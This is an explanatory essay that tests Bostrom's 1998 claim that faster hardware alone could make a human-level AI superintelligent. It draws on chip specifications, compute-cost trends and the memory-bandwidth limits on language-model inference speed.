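# Could better hardware alone turn a human-level AI into a superintelligence?

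## What is the argument that faster hardware would be enough?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Researchers often discuss reaching it through software, either with better algorithms or with AI systems that design their successors, but another argument relies on hardware. Computers have grown faster and cheaper for decades, and if a program could already think about as well as a person, better computers should let the same program think faster. In *The coming technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because hardware had improved so steadily.

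In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that AI has reached human level and that all work on its software then stops. The AIs learn nothing new, but chips keep improving. After 18 months the hardware runs twice as fast, so the AI thinks twice as fast. "A few more doublings" then produce what Bostrom calls a weak superintelligence, an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed.

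The passage runs to a few sentences and does a limited job in the paper. Bostrom expected human-level AIs to help build better AIs, and he expected funding to rise as machines reached human level. The hardware argument is a floor under those expectations, since it would hold even if software stood still. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. A human-level AI exists: a program that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a capable person can do, at about the same quality.
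2. The computing available to this program limits how fast or how well it works.
3. The computing available keeps doubling.
4. Each doubling turns into faster thinking or greater ability, although the program's design stays the same.
5. Enough extra speed or ability makes the system a superintelligence.

Bostrom defends some of these at length and others only briefly. To support the idea that computing power limits AI, he points to the field's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers worked on machines with about the computing power of an insect and got roughly insect-level intelligence. This is evidence that a program needs a certain amount of computing power to reach human level, but it is much weaker evidence of what a program gains from more computing power after that.

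### How fast the doublings come

The claim that computing keeps doubling rests on Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Bostrom recounts that Moore observed in 1965 that circuit density on microchips was doubling every year, and predicted in 1975 that it would double every two years from then on. Both statements concern how many transistors, the tiny switches inside a processor, fit on a given area, not how fast the processor runs. Bostrom extends the law to say that processor speed doubles every 18 months, because density and speed had so far risen together. He also saw that they might stop rising together, and proposed restating the law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that growth at about 1.5 times a year, or a doubling every 20 to 21 months.

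Bostrom doesn't say how many doublings he means by "a few". One doubling followed by a few more makes perhaps three to five in total, and the table compares these with ten doublings. The last column assumes, for the sake of his argument, that every doubling of computing power doubles the speed of thought.

| Doublings | Computing | Wait at 18 months each | Wait at 24 months each | Time to do a year's thinking |
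|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 4.5 years | 6 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 32 times | 7.5 years | 10 years | 11 days |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 15 years | 20 years | 8.6 hours |

The more dramatic descriptions of a sped-up mind belong in the bottom row. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), a draft he posted to a mailing list, describes a human mind copied into a computer and running a thousand times faster than the original, a speedup that a few hardware generations would not produce. To that mind, the outside world seems to slow down by the same factor.

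Bostrom thought that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, which ended in 2012, and that later forecasts would have to start from what is physically feasible. He also guessed that the neuroscience needed for human-level software would take until about 2012. So by his own dates, the doublings that were to follow human-level AI fall in the period for which he did not think the law was good evidence.

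### How much computing a mind needs

To estimate when computers would match the brain, Bostrom calculated the brain's processing power in two ways. The first counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each neuron has about 5,000 synapses (connections to other cells), signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10^17, which Bostrom reports as 10^17 operations a second. The second method, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, compares the human retina with computer programs that detect edges in images, then scales the result up to the whole brain. It gives 10^14 operations a second. Bostrom attributes the difference to redundancy in the brain. Large pools of neurons often fire together so that a signal stands out from the noise, and an efficient program might replace a block of a thousand neurons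 with something far simpler.

The two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings, which is more than "a few generations" would bring. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses benchmarks of 10^15 for the full brain and 10^14 for its cognitive part, both within Bostrom's range. This uncertainty affects when human-level AI could first run, but the hardware argument is about what would happen after that.

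Bostrom's later postscripts show that hardware can advance without similar progress in AI software. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's figure, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The same postscript mentions Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in much finer detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would require about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. In March 2008 he clarified that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

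All these figures measure processing speed, which Bostrom treated as the limit because he expected enough memory to come with it. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A synapse passes about 100 signals a second but stores, he guessed, only about one byte, so a machine fast enough to handle the signals would have far more memory than the synapses require. If Moravec's thousandfold shortcut worked, the machine might instead have perhaps a tenth of the memory needed, though Bostrom expected the shortcut to reduce the memory requirement too. This comparison covers only how much a machine can store, and how quickly data can move inside it is a separate limit. Bostrom touched on that limit in his postscript of October 1998, where he welcomed a method of stacking chips because the number of connections had been a bottleneck for neural networks built in hardware.

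### What would count as superintelligence

Bostrom opens the paper with a strict definition. A superintelligence has to be "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, and he names social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. Weak superintelligence does not clearly meet this definition. It has about the same abilities as a human brain, and nothing in the passage shows that a fast mind of ordinary ability would be wiser or more creative than the best people, even if it got much more work done.

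In October 1997 Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether a human brain would be a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997) that the answer was no if intelligence meant what he had elsewhere called smartness, and yes if it meant raw computing power. In the *FAQ* of the following year, Bostrom used the dog to explain strong superintelligence, which thinks better than a human mind as well as faster. He wrote that no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human one, but added that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be at all clear-cut. According to the 2005 postscript, a human mind copied into a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent, and strong superintelligence might follow if someone then enhanced the mind's architecture,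 which is a change of software.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, instead defines three forms of superintelligence, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". These two correspond closely to the weak and strong forms in the 1998 paper. A collective superintelligence, which has no counterpart in that paper, consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that companies come closest to this among existing things, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than current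 human groups.

Bostrom's 1998 paper excluded companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence. He argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A large crowd of human-level AIs might therefore count as a superintelligence under the 2014 definitions but not under the 1998 one.

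Some recent definitions are even more demanding. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time, or one year. The experts would put in at least 100,000 person-years. In that one year, a single human-level mind running 32 times faster than a person would put in 32 years of thinking.

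### When the clock starts

"A few generations" counts from the arrival of human-level AI, which is hard to date. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, distinguishes two meanings of the term: AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost and speed, and AI that can do so as cheaply as a human. The first might come years before the second, and it might be slow. A program that started at one eighth of human speed would need three doublings to reach human speed.

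Uneven skills make it harder to say when an AI reaches human level. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, observes that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, many will be far past human level by the time the last ones reach it. Genewein and colleagues require only median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first system to meet that standard to be superhuman at many of those tasks.

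The systems of 2026 show how much these two tests can differ. The same report lists, among recent feats of AI, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also lists clear weaknesses in continual learning (learning that continues after training), very long tasks and robust planning. AI could therefore reach the human median on most tasks well before it reaches human level in every skill. A system that passed the stricter test would have brought even its weakest skills up to human level, so it would already be superhuman in many fields before its first hardware upgrade.

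### Three ways to use the extra computing

Most leading AI systems today are large language models, which use computation at two stages. Training compute is the computation developers use to create a model. Software runs through vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the data well. Run-time compute, or inference compute, is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and usually produces them one after another, so tokens per second roughly measure its speed. It can also write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more run-time compute and can improve the answer. Bostrom's brain estimates are for run-time compute, the computation needed to run a mind rather than to create one.

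On the simplest reading of his claim, the same program runs faster but is otherwise unchanged. Its owner can get answers sooner or have the program do more thinking about each problem in the same time. The 1998 passage describes this case.

The owner could instead run more copies of the AI. Bostrom's postscript of August 2000 introduces this reading, probably unintentionally. IBM was then planning a supercomputer that would get its power from many processors working at once, rather than from much faster processors. Bostrom concluded that forecasters should ask how much computing a fixed sum buys. That is a sensible way to predict when hardware for one mind becomes affordable, but it weakens the link between hardware and speed of thought, because twice the computing for the same money may mean a second processor rather than one twice as fast. Bostrom considered brain-like computation so parallel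 that many moderately fast processors could run one mind. Where the work can't be divided that way, the second processor runs a second mind at the old speed.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the 2014 book, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with an internet search. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Genewein and colleagues likewise hold that more instances of a system do not make the individual model more intelligent, though they think large organisations of instances might be much more intelligent collectively.

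Developers could also use the new hardware to retrain the same design at a larger size, on more data. This would produce a different program, possibly with new skills. Bostrom's passage excludes retraining because its AIs acquire no new skills, so retraining supports only a looser version of the claim. Still, it is the main way the field has turned hardware into ability. Genewein and colleagues credit AI's recent success to larger models trained on more data with more computing, but they consider it unclear how further increases in scale will translate into capabilities.

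## How much more computing does each hardware generation bring?

Bostrom's 18-month doubling relied on processors becoming faster as their transistors shrank. Smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage and used less power, so a chip with more of them gave off about as much heat per square millimetre as before. Designers could then raise the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, without overheating the chip. Engineers call this pattern Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

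The pattern broke down in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages a transistor no longer turns off completely, so current leaks through it even when idle. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but could barely lower the voltage, so power density rose and clock speeds stalled. Desktop processors passed 3 gigahertz, or 3 billion steps a second, in the early 2000s. NVIDIA is the dominant maker of AI chips, and its 2026 data-centre chip, Rubin, runs at 2.38 gigahertz, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

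### The separate trends

When clock speeds stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors to do more work at once. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. GPUs suit AI because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, which is easy to divide into parts.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 of the company's chips. They found that from 2007 to 2025, the speed of each year's best chip at arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, grew 69 percent a year. Intel's desktop processors improved only a little faster in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still held. This time, though, power use also rose, from 171 watts for the best chip in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, and launch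 prices rose 23 percent a year.

To measure how much computing a dollar buys, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the combined performance and cost of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Transistor density is harder to track, but Rubin has 336 billion transistors and its predecessor Blackwell has 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026*. Both chips consist of two dies (pieces of silicon) about as large as factories can print, so most of the increase comes from greater density. The yearly rate in the table counts the step from Blackwell to Rubin as two years.

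| What grows | Growth a year | Doubling time | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | 27% | 2.9 years | Blackwell to Rubin |
| Clock speed | 12% | 6 years | Blackwell to Rubin |
| 16-bit operations per chip | 69% | 1.3 years | Best NVIDIA chip of each year |
| 16-bit operations per watt | 55% | 1.6 years | Best NVIDIA chip of each year |
| Operations per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years | All AI chips sold, 2023–2025 |
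| Memory capacity | 30% | 2.7 years | Best NVIDIA chip of each year |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 2.7 years | Best NVIDIA chip of each year |

The 69 percent partly reflects a redesign that NVIDIA cannot repeat. In 2016 it added circuits for 16-bit numbers, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in a single step. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Growth without such changes has been much slower. Epoch AI estimates from its hardware database that raw operations per second have risen about 20 percent a year, not counting the gains from tensor cores and smaller number formats.

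Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, has grown less than half as fast as the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. This matters because bandwidth largely determines how quickly a language model produces a single line of text.

### Four chips at the same precision

Advertised gains are larger than these trends, mainly because each new generation can compute with shorter numbers. A chip usually does twice as many operations a second when each number takes half as many bits. A program gets this speedup only if it is changed to use the shorter numbers and still works with their lower precision.

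Manufacturers also quote "sparse" figures, which, unlike "dense" ones, assume that the chip can skip many multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. In earlier generations this doubled the advertised speed, but only programs that forced half of their values to zero could benefit. Chu and colleagues explain that programmers mostly ignored the feature because it reduced accuracy.

The next table therefore compares dense 16-bit speed across four generations. NVIDIA lists both dense and sparse figures for the A100 but only a sparse one for the H100, so the table halves the H100 figure. The GB200 is a Blackwell module with two GPUs, and the table gives the figures for one of them. The power figures for Blackwell and Rubin come from Chu and colleagues. Blackwell's other figures come from NVIDIA and the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, and Rubin's come from NVIDIA.

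| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Rubin compared with A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 12.8 times |
| Dies in the package | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 times |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 186 | 288 | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 | 9.4 times |
| Maximum power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000–1,400 | 1,800–2,300 | 4.5 to 5.8 times |
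| Highest advertised speed in any format, trillion operations a second | 1,248 | 3,958 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 40 times |

Three generations multiplied the highest advertised speed by 40 but dense 16-bit speed by only 12.8. The 12.8-fold gain is 3.7 doublings in about six years, within the three to five doublings that "a few generations" means here. Rubin's package holds two dies instead of one, so the gain per die is 6.4 times. Rubin also draws much more power, so 16-bit speed per watt improved by only 2.2 to 2.8 times.

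The gains at fixed precision have also been shrinking. Dense 16-bit speed rose 3.2 times from the A100 to the H100, 2.5 times from the H100 to the GB200, and 1.6 times from the GB200 to Rubin. Without its second die, the GB200 would have been only 26 percent faster than the H100. Rubin does about as many 16-bit operations per watt as Blackwell, but roughly twice as many 8-bit operations.

Rubin's advertised 50,000 trillion operations a second is five times the GB200's dense speed in 4-bit arithmetic. Chu and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.5 to three changes: 40 percent more cores, a 25 percent faster clock, and circuits twice as wide for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The remaining factor of about 1.4 depends on a new feature that detects zeros while the program runs, and many engineers doubt that it will help much. NVIDIA did not widen the 16-bit circuits, so a program that kept using 16-bit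 numbers would get only the 1.6-fold speedup.

NVIDIA made the same choice with the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell that came out between the GB200 and Rubin. According to NVIDIA's specifications, dense 4-bit speed rose by half, while 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth did not change.

Memory bandwidth has grown faster lately. In an older survey, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, it doubled about every four years. From the A100 to Rubin it doubled every 1.9 years, and the last generation alone multiplied it by 2.4. More bandwidth helps a program whose speed depends on moving data, even if the program cannot use shorter numbers.

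NVIDIA claims even larger gains for whole systems. When it launched Rubin, NVIDIA (2026) said the platform would make tokens up to ten times cheaper than on Blackwell and train certain models with a quarter as many GPUs. The cost comparison is between two racks of 72 GPUs each, running a single model that has to reply quickly. A tenfold gain is larger than the improvement in any one chip specification, so it must also depend on how the chips, network and software work together. The figure is NVIDIA's own, and the company says it may change.

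### Better chips and more chips

The computing in the world's largest AI systems has grown much faster than the computing in any one chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025. The leading systems' performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, which the study attributes about equally to better chips (a factor of 1.6 a year) and more chips (also 1.6). Their power use doubled each year, and their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year.

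At the start of that period, in 2019, the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 chips and a power requirement of 13 megawatts. At the end, in March 2025, it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance, but needed 23 times the power and cost about 35 times as much.

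Sales of AI chips show the same split between quality and quantity. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. They bought 3.1 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, because they spent 1.6 times as much and got 1.9 times as much computing power per dollar. If all the chips sold since the start of 2023 were still running, their total computing power would have grown to about 3.5 times its initial level during 2025.

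Performance per dollar rose unusually fast that year. It hardly moved until mid-2024, then climbed quickly as Blackwell chips took over the market. Chips bought in 2024 delivered on average 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. Epoch adjusts for lower-precision arithmetic by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. The GB300 still scores about a third higher per dollar than the GB200 despite having the same 16-bit speed, so at least part of the measured gain probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

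Epoch AI's hardware database gives a slower long-run improvement of 30 percent a year for leading chips. That estimate covers a longer period and includes the cost of the server around each chip, while the newer 49 percent estimate covers the chips alone. The table shows how much improvement each rate would bring over six years, or three NVIDIA generations.

| Measure | Rate or comparison used | Gain over six years | Doublings |
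|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | A100 to Rubin, dense 16-bit | 12.8 times | 3.7 |
| One watt | A100 to Rubin, dense 16-bit | 2.2 to 2.8 times | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| One dollar | 30% to 49% a year | 5 to 11 times | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| The largest AI supercomputer | 2.5 times a year | 244 times | 7.9 |
| The total stock of AI computing | 3.1 times a year, as sales grew in 2025 | about 900 times | 9.8 |

Only the first three rows describe better hardware. The last row would require annual spending on AI chips to reach about $3.7 trillion, if spending and value both kept growing as they did in 2025. Computing per dollar, the measure Bostrom suggested, takes roughly five to eight years to double three times and nine to thirteen years to double five times, which is slower than his 18 months per doubling.

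The last two rows still matter, because a company with a human-level program could buy more machines as soon as suppliers could deliver them, without waiting for a better chip. But it would have to pay full price for that computing, and most of it would come from additional processors rather than faster ones.

### How much of the falling price of AI is hardware?

The price of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen much faster than the price of computing. Most of that decline comes from software, so it overstates how much hardware has improved.

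In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the decline in cost on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a test by the price per token to get the cost of running the whole test. They then estimated how that cost changed between April 2024 and November 2025 among models with the same score. For the models that offered the best value, it fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on the mathematics test.

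They compare this with an earlier analysis for Epoch AI by Cottier and colleagues (2025), which found that the price per token at a fixed score fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. The results differ partly because newer models often write long chains of reasoning, which can make a full answer expensive even when each token is cheap. Measuring the cost of the whole test accounts for those extra tokens. Cottier and colleagues also included 2023, when prices may have dropped unusually fast because the technology was new.

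Gundlach and colleagues isolated the effect of better software by dividing out hardware improvement, using Epoch's figure of 30 percent a year. They took this to mean a 30 percent fall in cost, so hardware becomes 1.43 times cheaper each year. They also looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition leaves little room for profit on them. On GPQA-Diamond, the yearly factor of 5.3 is the product of roughly 3.2 from better algorithms, 1.4 from hardware and 1.2 from lower profit margins.

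Because these factors multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms. On that basis, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the decline on the science test and a seventh on the mathematics test. Both shares would be somewhat smaller if Epoch's figure meant 30 percent more computing per dollar, as described in its database, and somewhat larger at the newer rate of 49 percent.

If a program's software never changes, only the hardware factor lowers its cost. A job that cost $100 would cost about $49 after two years of better hardware. With all three factors, the same quality of result would cost about $3.50.

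The estimates are uncertain. The 90 percent range for the science test runs from 2.4 to 11.5 times a year, and the programming test has so few data points that its range includes the possibility of no decline. Hardware and software effects are also hard to separate. If a provider converts a model to 4-bit numbers because new chips handle them quickly, both the conversion and the chip contribute to the improvement.

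Hardware's share of the decline in cost also varies with the level of performance. The cost of a given score on the science test fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year among the weakest models, against 31 among the strongest. Hardware improvement of 1.43 times a year could account for about two thirds of the decline for the weakest group and only a tenth for the strongest. Software savings seem to be greatest when a capability is new, as it would be in the first human-level AI. An argument that assumes software stops improving at that point therefore leaves out what has recently been the larger source of savings.

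### Physical and supply limits

Some of the recent gains cannot continue for long. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers took two halvings, and only two more remain before a number is a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains could continue. Dies are also already near the maximum size that the printing equipment allows, so a larger processor needs more dies in each package, with more silicon to buy and more heat to remove.

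Energy is a more basic constraint. At full power, Rubin uses about half a picojoule (5 × 10^-13 joules) for each 16-bit operation. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for erasing one bit at room temperature, which is more than a hundred million times smaller. Each operation involves many bits, but the gap is still enormous in principle.

Present transistors cannot close most of this gap. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts to alter its current tenfold, and several such steps to switch cleanly between on and off. The operating voltage therefore cannot fall very far, which limits energy savings because the energy of each switch grows with the square of the voltage. The same limit ended Dennard scaling. Engineers can still save energy by shortening wires or moving data less often, and three more doublings in speed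 remain possible. But a chip eight times as fast as Rubin would draw about 18 kilowatts at Rubin's efficiency, and 6.5 to 8 kilowatts if efficiency improved as much as it did over the last three generations.

Many data centre owners already face this limit. Chu and colleagues report that several large operators run their GPUs below maximum power to get more work from each watt. On Rubin, the highest setting raises a rack's power draw by 20 percent but its performance by much less. If a site cannot get more electricity, its computing can grow only as fast as efficiency improves. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of leading supercomputers grows 1.34 times a year, which compounds to 5.8 times in six years, or about two and a half doublings.

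Memory limits the supply of AI chips as well as their speed. These chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. NVIDIA wanted Rubin's memory to reach 22 terabytes a second, well above the industry standard, and its suppliers struggled to achieve that. Chu and colleagues expected early shipments to be closer to 20, and NVIDIA now lists 19.2. Chu and colleagues also thought that Micron, one of the three main suppliers, was effectively no longer a contender to supply Rubin's memory, and that the price of ordinary memory had risen sharply.

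Even before this shortage, memory was becoming cheaper only slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that among the best chips of each year, memory capacity and bandwidth per dollar of chip price each grew by only about 6 percent a year, a rate that takes about twelve years to double them. On a fixed budget, a program limited by memory would therefore gain far less each year than one limited by arithmetic, which would gain 30 to 49 percent.

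Electricity and construction determine how fast the number of chips can grow. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, equal to the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses that much electricity. Companies may get around this by spreading a training run over several locations.

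Chip factories, power stations and high-voltage lines commonly take years from planning to operation, so a company that suddenly wanted far more computing would at first have to compete for machines that already existed or were on order.

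## How much faster would the same program think and work?

When today's language models write, their chips spend most of the time waiting for data from memory, so total computing power can grow a great deal while a single line of thought speeds up much less. Bostrom assumed that hardware twice as fast would make an AI think twice as fast, which would be true if arithmetic limited the speed.

### The bandwidth limit

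A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to move the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, from memory to its arithmetic units. Many models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the chip moves only these active weights. Each weight is used in just one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic units finish quickly and sit idle until more weights arrive.

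This sets an upper limit on the speed of one stream of text:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights and stores each in one byte. A GB200 chip reads 8 terabytes a second. It can read those 100 gigabytes 80 times a second, so it writes at most 80 tokens a second. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the weights, they can all read at once, and the limit rises to 640 tokens a second.

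The formula does not include arithmetic speed, so the GB300, which improved on the GB200's arithmetic but not its bandwidth, would still be limited to 80 tokens a second. A Rubin chip, with 19.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, would raise the limit to 192.

The formula also works for small devices. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second and runs a model of 8 billion weights at half a byte each. The limit is 19 tokens a second, which is about what current flagship phones achieve. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) illustrates how much arithmetic capacity goes unused. An A100 running a model of 7 billion weights could generate about 145 tokens a second for one user, but its arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000.

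When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times after loading it once, so its reading speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A chip with much faster arithmetic but only slightly more memory bandwidth therefore speeds up reading more than writing.

### One fast stream or many slow ones

Operators use the idle arithmetic units by batching, which is processing many users' requests together. The chip loads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. *SiFAR* (2026) explains that batching raises total output but slows each user's stream.

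Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. It equals pC/(2B), where p is the number of bytes per weight, C is the chip's operations per second and B is its bandwidth. For an H100 using 8-bit numbers, this is about 300 requests. In the simplest case, up to that many users could share the chip without slowing each other down.

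In practice they do, because each user also brings a context, the text the model has read and written so far. The model stores intermediate results for every token in the context and must read them again for each new token. Users with different contexts cannot share these results. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 has 244 gigabytes of weights, and each user with a context of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes of reading per token. With more than about seven such users, reading the contexts takes longer than reading the weights.

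Contexts also take up memory. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 27 billion weights on two H100 chips to serve agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in steps and call other software along the way. Each request received about 30 tokens a second with up to 15 agents running at once, but only about 10 with up to 25, largely because the contexts no longer fit in memory and the chips had to process them again.

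*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by NVIDIA researchers, calculates the best possible performance of idealised hardware running Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. A system of 128 chips could give one user 776 tokens a second, or it could serve about 12,000 users at 28 tokens a second each, producing over 400 times as much text in total.

An owner who normally runs a human-level model in large batches could speed up one copy the day the model arrives, without new hardware, by giving that copy a larger share of the machine. Each token would cost far more. New hardware lowers that cost and raises the top speed, but how much faster any one copy thinks cannot be inferred from a rise in total computing power.

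### Why extra chips stop helping

If eight chips are faster than one, a rich owner might try a thousand. The difficulty is that chips sharing a model have to combine their partial results several times in each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each exchange takes only microseconds, but a model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer needs 320 of them for every token. Erdil's simplest formula for the time per token is:

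time per token = 2 × L × r × t × (√N − 1) + W/(N × B)

Here L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay between neighbouring chips, N the number of chips, W the bytes of weights and B the bandwidth of each chip. Adding chips shortens the second part, the time spent reading weights, but lengthens the first, the time spent communicating. Beyond some number of chips, buying more slows the model down.

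The table applies this formula to the model with 100 billion active weights, assuming 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond.

| Chips | Tokens a second without delays | Tokens a second with delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 320 | 266 |
| 8 | 640 | 366 |
| 12 | 960 | 382 |
| 32 | 2,560 | 297 |
| 64 | 5,120 | 214 |

In the table's example, about twelve chips give the highest speed, and 64 are slower than four. For large models spread over many chips, Erdil finds that top speed grows roughly with the cube root of bandwidth if the delays stay the same. Eight times the bandwidth would then double the speed, and 32 times would raise it 3.2 times. The table's example would gain somewhat more from eight times the bandwidth. Its top speed would rise 2.6 times, to about 1,010 tokens a second, partly because three chips would then be enough.

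Erdil's fuller calculation also includes the fixed time it takes to start each exchange and each piece of arithmetic. For Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model with 70 billion weights, it gives a top speed of 105 tokens a second on NVIDIA's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, so two hardware generations make one stream only 45 percent faster.

Davies and colleagues are much more optimistic than Erdil about large systems. In their calculations for Llama 3 405B, going from 8 chips to 128 raises one user's speed ninefold, from 86 to 776 tokens a second. Erdil puts the top speed for a model of this size at 122 tokens a second on H100s. The chips differ, but most of the disagreement probably comes from the assumed delays in communication between chips. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange in large systems and leave out software overheads, while Erdil assumes almost 7 microseconds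 before the chips have sent any data. With the shorter delay, quadrupling the bandwidth roughly triples the speed.

So the benefit to one line of thought depends heavily on whether engineers can shorten these delays. The speed of light would allow much shorter ones, since light crosses a metre in about 3 billionths of a second. Long contexts also support the more optimistic view, because they add data to read without adding exchanges, which makes bandwidth matter more.

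Software can also reduce the waiting. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts or replaces each prediction by a rule that keeps the probability of every output the same as if it had worked alone. Erdil estimates that the large model would accept about 80 percent of the predictions, which roughly doubles the speed of the 405-billion-weight model at a similar cost per token. But operators already use such methods, so a human-level AI would probably have this gain before its first hardware upgrade.

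Larger models run more slowly. By Erdil's rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. If the first human-level AI is much larger than current models, some of the later speedup will only bring it up to the speed of current models.

### How fast models ran in 2026

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. The median speed in this daily use was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. Leaving out the pause before the first token of each step, about 3.1 seconds, raises the Codex figure to 61.3. A typical step produced 214 tokens, which take 3.5 seconds to write at that speed, so the pause was nearly as long as the writing.

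Customers can pay for more speed. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code users, fast mode runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster with no loss of quality. According to the version for software developers, the gain is mainly in writing speed, not in the pause before the first token. Anthropic does not explain how it gets the extra speed, but smaller batches would have this effect.

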